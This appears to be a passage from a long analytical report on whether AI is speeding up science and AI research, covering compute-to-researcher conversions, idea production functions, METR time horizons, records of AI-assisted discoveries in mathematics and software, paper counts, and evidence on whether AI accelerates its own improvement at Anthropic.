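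| Workers OpenAI could run in 2025 | Fourfold growth | Tenfold growth | 25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (brain estimate) | 61 months | 37 months | 26 months |
| 7 million (Epoch AI's median) | 25 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 80 million (thinking speed) | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months |

If AI labour grows tenfold a year, each tenfold error in the conversion rate moves the parity date by one year. The brain estimate is 70 times lower than Epoch AI's median, but using it delays parity by only 22 months. A tenfold error moves the date by about 20 months if growth is fourfold a year, and by under nine months if it is 25-fold. Growth in the number of human researchers would delay parity by two months at most.

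This is why people who disagree enormously about what one AI worker is worth can still roughly agree about dates. But the effect of a conversion error is limited to a year only while the growth lasts. If computing power stopped growing when AI labour was estimated at a tenth of the human total, it would seem that parity would never be reached, but if the estimate was ten times too low, it already had been.

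On the middle estimate, OpenAI reaches parity in December 2026. Including other companies would make the date earlier, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Few people would say that a tenth of one company's capacity now produces as much science and engineering as 12 million researchers. Equal labour on this estimate doesn't imply equal output, because the estimate covers only tasks AI can do and because research doesn't turn labour into progress at a fixed rate.

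### Why equal labour need not mean equal progress

Economists describe the relation between research effort and progress with an idea production function. A common form is

growth rate of technology = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is ½, doubling the pace takes four times the effort. A positive β means ideas become harder to find as technology advances, so the same effort brings slower growth.

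Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) measured this slowdown in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, growth per unit of research effort had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or by half about every 13 years.

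An economy in that position has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. The number of researchers worldwide grows by 4.4% a year, so it doubles about every 16 years. If the American figures held for the whole world, human research effort would be growing slightly too slowly to sustain a constant rate of economic growth.

If AI effort reached parity with human effort and the two simply added, total effort would double, but with λ at ½ the pace of progress would rise by only 41%. How fast AI effort keeps growing after parity matters more. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this growth would bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

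As a rough check, the table uses the formula to estimate how much progress would follow if AI effort started equal to human effort and kept growing for ten years, while ideas became harder to find at the rate Bloom and his colleagues measured. The results are in years of progress at the present pace.

| Yearly growth in AI effort | λ = 1 | λ = ½ | λ = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 240 years | 170 years | 80 years |
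| Tenfold | 360 years | 290 years | 160 years |

Even at λ = ¼, where doubling the pace takes sixteen times the effort, a decade brings 80 years of progress or more. The difficulty of finding ideas therefore doesn't refute Forethought's argument by itself, because the exponential growth in effort is much faster than the decline in research productivity that Bloom and his colleagues found.

However, tenfold annual growth for ten years would multiply AI effort by ten billion, and the table assumes that one value of λ holds over that whole range. Trammell finds that assumption implausible. His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

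Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the usual model. More research effort helps only as long as existing tools and methods can divide the work among researchers and combine the results. If those tools and methods improve as fast as effort grows, the ceiling has no effect. If they improve more slowly, progress accelerates more slowly or settles at a faster but steady rate. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, but Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling once, not remove it.

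Nobody has measured the ceiling for AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start repeating work. If the ceiling is low, most of the added effort in the table above could be worthless.

Faster thinking might get around part of the limit. AI 2027's 2025 *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company would run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. That would provide as many hours of thought as about 210 million people working 40-hour weeks. Each copy could also do a working year of thinking in under two days, even if each step depended on the last. Adding more people at normal speed wouldn't shorten that kind of thinking. The copies would still have to wait for the results of their experiments.

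### Work that does not add up

Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that shows another way counting workers can mislead. In the model, researchers improving an algorithm are like people picking apples, and an AI agent is like a robot that helps them. The robot is cheap and picks every apple it can reach, including some that people had missed, but it can't reach the higher ones.

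Suppose a person and a robot each pick four apples. The person picks some from high in the tree, while the robot strips the lowest branches. Their output is the same, but the robot can't then replace the person, because it can't reach the remaining apples.

Cunningham and Shetty estimated that, as of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work. Running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth, because the second run mostly found the same improvements as the first. On a single problem, the first agent might save a week of work and the thousandth almost nothing, so a researcher-equivalent has no fixed value.

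Copies could still add up if they worked on different problems. If each problem yields one researcher-week of progress, AI would need about 600 million separate problems a year to match 12 million researchers who each work 50 weeks. Engineering may have that many, because factories, bridges and programs all have small faults of their own, but solving many small, separate problems would be a poor way to look for dark matter.

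Iyer concludes that AI lacks the research taste to find groundbreaking ideas. The model doesn't establish this, because it describes how high an agent can reach but not why. It also allows for better agents. A new AI that can reach work worth a month of a researcher's time can go back over every tree in the model, so returns diminish within each generation of AI but not necessarily from one generation to the next.

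### How long a task AI can finish

The usual measure of how long a task AI can complete is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI attempt the same tasks, and estimates the length at which the AI's success rate falls to half.

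*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the best models had horizons of around 110 minutes, and that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that testers could check, and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

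Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days, while much research takes months or years. If the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in the late summer of 2027, a working year (2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028 and five working years in mid-2029. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach a working year in mid-2030 and five in late 2031.

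Success half the time isn't enough for a long project, though. A year's work contains about 74 stages of 27 hours. An agent that had to complete them in order, with a 50% chance at each and no way to notice its mistakes, would almost never finish. It would need a chance of more than 99% at each stage to have an even chance of finishing. Real agents can test their work and try again, and a person who checks each stage can catch most failures. But that person is still doing part of the research, so the agent's hours can't simply replace a researcher's.

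The horizons are uncertain, mainly because few people have done the longest tasks. METR often had to guess how long these would take a human, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra thought at the time that her January forecast for the end of 2026, a median of 24 hours, was much too conservative. METR's November figure is close to that median, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

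The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than their absolute level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the measured times humans took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between testers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 3.6-month doubling time, an error of that size shifts any projected date by about four months. He could not rule out the more serious possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the human times too short for those tasks and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

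A larger doubt is whether the tests resemble research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, its figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolating METR's results from a general index of AI ability gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models.

Those gaps probably exaggerate the problem. Naam's comparison is with an extrapolation, not horizons METR measured directly. Real research also includes ideas that don't work, on which the best human would fail too. The difference is smaller at 50% reliability. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

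If the horizon for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from three hours to a working year in slightly under three years. If it doubled every seven months, that would take five and a half years. Naam thinks even that comparison may be too generous, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts he criticises had predicted. Four months is a short record, but slower growth would delay the date much more than a lower starting point would.

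## What the record of discoveries shows

Counting discoveries avoids having to convert chips into workers. If AI is adding a lot to research, theorems, faster algorithms and other findings should be appearing more often than before. METR looked for such a change in its August 2026 study, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, using every public series of discoveries it could find. It picked January 2026 as the date when AI's effects might first have become visible.

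### How METR looked for a change

METR counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a rewritten program that runs faster. For each series, it looked for a change in how quickly discoveries accumulated. The series include everyone's discoveries, so METR didn't have to decide how much credit AI deserved for each one. The study is a rough version of the with-and-without comparison, using the trend before 2026 as an estimate of what people would have achieved without AI.

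The old trend may be a poor guide to what would have happened without AI. More money, a new prize or a change in reporting habits could raise a series in 2026 without AI. An unchanged slope could also hide an effect of AI if ideas were getting harder to find and progress would otherwise have slowed. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. The study also had only about seven months of data after January, which is plenty for software flaws, which people report every week, but very little for a list of problems where one is solved every few years.

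### Flaws in software

Reports of software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes an attacker could exploit, rose most sharply. The last column of the table scales METR's part-year counts up to a full year.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
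| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times |

By early August, the US National Vulnerability Database, which covers all kinds of software, had recorded as many vulnerabilities as in all of 2025, a pace about 1.7 times that year's. So the products with the fastest growth in reported vulnerabilities aren't typical, and they started from very small numbers.

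METR confirmed 18 of the 39 OpenSSL reports as AI discoveries, and another nine came from finders with links to AI. But only 37 of the Firefox reports and 26 of Microsoft's mention AI. Without those 37, Firefox would still have been on course for nearly two and a half times its 2025 total. Either people searched much harder without AI, or many of those who used it didn't say so. Microsoft told its customers in July to expect more fixes because AI was helping defenders find more problems, which favours the second explanation.

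Many of the extra flaws were minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 reports linked to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. VulnCheck, a security company, found that the number of vulnerabilities attackers had exploited rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number newly catalogued rose by 45%. The gap may close, since attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw. It may also persist because programmers repair the flaws first.

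The growth may not continue at this pace, because part of the 2026 total is a backlog of mistakes programmers have made over decades, which finders can clear only once. A given AI model can find only some of these mistakes, and once it has, the count could fall even though the model is as good as ever. Newer models will find subtler flaws, though, and people and AI agents keep writing code with new mistakes.

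### Faster algorithms

METR found no clear change in seven series on the efficiency of algorithms. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo chess rating scale since 2013. As of August, its developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, an AI system from Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but that wasn't an unusually large improvement for the contest.

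Stockfish is good evidence because developers improve it year-round. Some of the other series could hardly have shown a change. One tracks Gurobi, a commercial program for mixed-integer programming, which means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to put on a route. Gurobi's yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 were each faster than the one before, by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. METR had no 2026 release to add, so this series can't show whether progress sped up in 2026. The record for compressing a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia text hasn't changed since October 2023, and one new entry would completely change what that series shows.

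That happened with matrix multiplication, another of METR's flat series. Multiplying two large n by n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps, and mathematicians want to find the smallest exponent ω. The school method gives 3. The record was 2.371339 in 2024, and the six improvements since 2010 had together lowered it by only 0.0024. In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, according to Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). This lowered the record by about 50 times as much as the previous six improvements combined.

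The new exponent probably won't make any program faster in practice. It describes how the work grows as the tables become enormous, and methods with a low exponent are often slower than simpler ones on tables of practical size. METR had noted that AI could improve methods for particular small sizes but had not improved the exponent. AI has now made a great advance in the theory of algorithms, but as of August the public records for programs that people run showed no acceleration. AI companies may have improved such programs in private.

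### Mathematics through October

When METR published, its evidence of acceleration in mathematics was weak. It checked five established lists of open problems, including David Hilbert's from 1900, Stephen Smale's from 1998 and the Millennium Prize problems from 2000, and found three problems that people had solved with AI in 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude found a counterexample to one of them, the Jacobian conjecture. The other two were on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems, of which people had solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025.

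Paul Erdős's problems are much more numerous, but the dates of their solutions are unreliable. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the main website between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although some had been solved years before. The website's count therefore partly measures how quickly people notice old solutions. METR's own dates show a rise in solutions in 2024, which METR couldn't explain, and another in 2026, when AI produced many solutions. Whatever caused the first rise may also have contributed to the second.

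By December these doubts mattered much less. On 6 October, a few weeks after its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released hundreds of papers by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover around 6% of them. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, which makes the release less narrow than AI's earlier successes. When OpenAI's model settled Erdős's unit distance problem with a counterexample in May, several of the experts OpenAI had consulted noted that a proof would have been much richer mathematically, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

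Mathematicians could check 42% of the October results straight away because these came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard this as normal for research mathematics.

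One of the most impressive results was about the Riemann zeta function. The points where it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The unknown ones lie in a strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down its middle. The OpenAI model proved that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver that narrowed to nothing. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

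### What people contributed

Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after working on it with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

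No human has read the proof in the ordinary sense. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version but stopped calling it readable when it passed 250,000 pages. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had been showing for months to other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it holds up, people would have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI at about the same time, and in a form they could read.

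Three other results from the same months show how much the division of labour varies:

- **VP ≠ VNP.** This is an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed it in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their definitions look almost the same, but the permanent turns out to need far more additions and multiplications. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs with Lean versions on 23 November, as Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). People supplied the question and decades of theory about it.
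- **The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.** Michael Freedman showed in 1982 that certain four-dimensional spaces match the ordinary sphere if one may deform them roughly. The conjecture says that they also match smoothly, with no creases. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in six papers dated 4 December, with a Lean proof of the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).
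- **Elliptic-curve ranks.** An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how rich a supply of fractional solutions it has. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine, whose weekly column *Transformation* covers AI in mathematics. Here people contributed the central method, and AI helped to apply it.

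The October results needed the least direct help. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the results used, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service, though the result on the zeta function needed more than the standard procedure.

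But a result from a short prompt can still depend on a lot of human work. METR points out that experts may have chosen the problems, shaped the training or checked the answers. For example, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude in general terms to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced an unexpected result about the zeta function, which Anthropic published in August. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work, and another employee helped Claude write it in Lean.

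The models also use methods that people invented. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, from a paper with Sabine Braun, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be farther apart. He called the solutions deeply creative. Human mathematicians also borrow tricks and get credit for seeing where they apply, so the reuse of Sauer's trick is a poor reason to deny AI the same credit. The AI-alone comparison therefore has to let AI start from the existing literature, as people do.

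### Whether AI now outproduces mathematicians

AI almost certainly outperforms people on the number of famous problems solved. Damon Binder, who studies AI risk at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tried to measure the change in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Of the 300 most important open problems on his list, 95 were solved in 2026. AI systems, or people working with them, solved 88, and people alone solved seven, according to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026). The same article puts the progress of the last six months at about 25 years of research at the old rate, or 50 times as fast.

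The 88 include proofs in which a human expert played a large part, such as that of the Riemann hypothesis, so they can't all count as AI's own work. The October release is better evidence for the AI-alone comparison. Leech and colleagues note that it includes 90 of the top 500 open problems, as ranked by AI systems. Even if half of the 90 needed substantial human help or later turned out to be wrong, the remaining 45 would be several times the seven that people solved without AI. The two rankings differ, but not by enough to reverse a gap of that size.

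Seven is also too low an estimate of what people would have achieved without AI. Many of the best mathematicians spent 2026 working with AI or trying to understand its proofs, and some must have dropped problems they expected AI to solve first. Binder's extrapolation from earlier years avoids this, but it assumes people would have kept solving problems at a steady rate. As Masullo's draft suggests, human work already under way might have settled some of the 88 soon anyway.

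Cost makes the contrast greater. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If all 4,000 attempts cost about as much each, the whole batch cost between $400,000 and $4 million. World R&D spending is about $300,000 per researcher per year, so the same money would pay for one to 13 researchers for a year. They would be very lucky to solve one famous problem between them. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the model, which was surely much larger, but OpenAI can also use the model for other things.

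However, solving famous problems is only a small part of what mathematicians do. Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, thinks it plausible that about 250,000 living people have doctorates in mathematics. Most of those who do research prove smaller results, simplify old proofs, or work out which definitions are worth having. There is no list of missing definitions, so Binder's method can't measure whether AI is good at finding them.

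Some mathematicians go further and say that theorems aren't the product of mathematics. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, make a similar argument about the October release. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after others have read it, criticised it and used it. They now say that large numbers of unreadable proofs use up the limited attention this process depends on, and they call the release industrial pollution.

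This objection is right that a proof nobody understands is worth less than one people can learn from. But if we define the product of mathematics as human understanding, AI working alone could never outproduce people, however much it discovered. A fairer test is whether anyone, human or AI, can build on the results. By this test the October release did quite well. Four of its other papers cite the result on the zeta function, and outsiders had already written a follow-up. The release's solution to another famous problem, whether an algorithm can determine which equations have fractional solutions, relies on two of its other new results.

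A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Hundreds of papers work out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and all of those conclusions now hold. However, Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects uses to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas, though people may be happy to leave that understanding to AI as well. In that case, AI could run the whole process without being limited by how slowly humans read.

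### How a count can mislead

Even for theorems, the total depends heavily on how one counts. The Riemann hypothesis was on Hilbert's list, Smale's list and the Millennium list, so adding up solutions across METR's lists would count its proof three times. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, but that is one discovery. The October result on the zeta function became a special case of the full Riemann hypothesis within seven weeks, but a tally still includes both.

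Small problems distort the total much more. Techno | Phil | oSoph reports that volunteers and their AI agents solved about 2,000 minor problems in a few weeks through the website Left to Solve. That is more than five times as many as in the October release, though mathematicians would not consider it more important. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI uses mathematicians' opinions to sort its own collection of open problems into tiers of significance. Any better count needs such judgements, and the people making them may disagree.

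Biology had a more extreme case years earlier. AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predicted protein structures, while the Protein Data Bank, which has collected structures from experiments since 1971, holds about 250,000. By number, AlphaFold has produced about 800 times as many structures as all the world's structural biologists. If each of the 200 million would have taken a PhD student five years, the total is a billion years of PhD time, the figure Demis Hassabis gives.

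The European Bioinformatics Institute, which hosts the database, estimated in 2022 that about 35% of the predictions were highly accurate and another 45% were good enough for many uses. Many predictions are also closely related, and Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe*, sorted the database into about 2.3 million groups of similar shapes. The 250,000 experimental structures include many near-duplicates too, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, AlphaFold's total can change almost a hundredfold depending on what counts as a separate structure. AlphaFold also learned from the experimental structures, so it could not have made its predictions without the work that looks so small in the count.

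GNoME, a Google DeepMind project to predict new crystals, shows the problem even better because few of its predictions have been tested. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, with about 380,000 classed as the most stable. Google DeepMind described the 2.2 million as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge, which implies a normal pace of about 2,750 crystals a year. At that pace, the 380,000 stable ones would take about 140 years. Experimenters had independently made 736 of the structures, which is evidence that the method works, but people could already make those crystals.

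In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the stable structures and found very little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful all at once. Some were minor variations on known compounds, and many contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical materials. They also objected to calling the compounds "materials" before anyone had shown what they could do.

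A claim to have made a new compound also needs checking. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made about 40 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed its measurements and concluded that none of them were new. They thought the laboratory had misidentified most of what it made. Identifying what is in a powder takes skill and time, and a large number of unchecked crystals is much weaker evidence of progress than the same number of checked theorems.

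### Paper counts

The number of papers is the most common measure of scientific output, and in some fields it has begun to rise very quickly. Mathematicians post most of their papers on arXiv, a free online repository. METR found that submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. The monthly average for 2025 was 368, so the growth came within about six months. METR says the number of submissions clearly isn't an index of discoveries.

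Counting papers also makes OpenAI's October release look small, although it solved more famous problems than mathematicians had solved in many years. Its 722 papers equal about two months of combinatorics submissions at the 2025 rate, and combinatorics is only one branch of mathematics.

In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), James Brand looked for changes in scientific papers by analysing about 70,000 from arXiv, along with titles, abstracts and other details of nearly all the rest. The number of papers in the artificial intelligence category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other categories showed only a slight acceleration. The average paper had no more figures, tables or theorems than before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Established authors appeared on more papers each year, but mainly because teams had grown. Their output was roughly flat when Brand divided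 the credit for each paper among its authors.

Brand also had GPT-5.4 check 4,800 proofs for mistakes. If mathematicians were using AI to review their work before posting it, the mistakes that AI can catch should have become rarer. They hadn't, and in 2025 they were slightly more common, if anything. GPT-5.4 must have misjudged some of the proofs, but it reviewed papers from every year, so its errors shouldn't affect the trend much. He guesses that not everyone is checking every proof with AI.

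Most of Brand's comparisons end in 2025, before combinatorics submissions doubled and before AI started solving famous problems, so they show only that AI hadn't transformed ordinary academic work by then. His counts would also miss any improvement in the quality of results that didn't increase the number of papers. GPT-5.4 rated recent theorems as no more original or important than older ones, but Brand doesn't put much trust in such AI judgements.

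Software may help explain why output can grow so unevenly. Brand cites research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI increased the lines of code programmers produced more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of finished releases. If research follows the same pattern, drafts and experiments will increase first, then papers, and then discoveries, which will increase the least.

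## Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

Much of the disagreement over dates is about what happens once AI does most AI research. If each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, AI could go from matching the best AI researchers to beating experts in every field within a year or so. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, the same advance could take many years, and its speed would depend mostly on how many chips companies can buy.

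Two people can therefore agree about when AI will automate AI research and still disagree by a decade about when it will reach the aggregate threshold. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's assessment of Anthropic is strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had believed, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

### When the feedback sustains itself

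Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if a company adds no staff, chips or other outside resources. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because each improvement might be harder for the machines to make than the last. I. J. Good, however, thought full automation would guarantee it.

For the acceleration to sustain itself, each gain in AI's ability must raise research effort by more than the next gain requires. Cunningham and colleagues write this as a product of three numbers:

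return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in ability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets the return at 1. This means that once algorithms are twice as efficient, a company needs about twice the effort to keep improving them at the same pace. The third number is about 6.5 when ability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of many tests on one scale. At that value, gaining one point requires algorithms roughly 15% more efficient.

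Each point therefore makes the next one about 15% harder to get. The paper's threshold is 15% because the better AI has to offset that added difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by 15% to meet the threshold.

The estimate of the actual gain, 9% per point, comes from a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A 9% gain for each of the 16 points compounds to about that much.

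A few percentage points above or below the threshold make a large difference over time. Suppose a company's AI is gaining 30 points a year, and its staff and chips stay fixed. At exactly the threshold, the next 30 points take a year. If each point raises research effort by 20%, those 30 points take about eight months, and the 30 after that take less than four. If each point raises effort by 9%, every point takes 7% longer than the one before, and the next 30 take more than three years.

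But we can't tell from this calculation which side of the threshold AI companies are on. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. On the other hand, they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only people's work, which is just part of research. If experiments matter as much as labour, quadrupling the labour only doubles total effort, and the gain is about 4% a point.

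The feedback could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing a model needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, the model would still need half as much computing as before, so its efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with methods that take few resources to test, such as ways to run a finished model faster, and less with the design of new kinds of model.

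Progress can speed up without meeting the condition. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives writing, printing and digital networks as older examples of inventions that let more people work in parallel and saved them from repeating one another's work. Those gains can outweigh the growing difficulty of each new improvement. So an AI company that is moving faster than it used to may still need more people and chips to keep accelerating.

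### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR was not paid, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

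METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

With models from all developers included, the figure drops to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The public scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the wider comparison is the more reliable one, the speed-up is about 40%.

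The shape of the change is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models in METR's chart rule out a single large step with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace, though he says someone who looked only at public models could argue for it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. A company may not be able to repeat a jump that comes from training a much larger model, so on this reading the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's figure of 1.9.

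METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate and most of the other key evidence, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

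Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. It may, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them.

Anthropic's public statements leaned toward understatement, even though its coming share sale is a reason to suspect it of exaggerating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that still fell short of a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed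 the company's early-warning threshold.

### Why 1.7 times is a large number

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project drew a figure of 1.7 from METR's estimates, and simple arithmetic comes close to it. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times what it was, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Adding this to the original pace of 1 gives 1.72. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.8. The ends of the range that METR says would not surprise it, 1.3 and 3, give 1.24 and 2.6.

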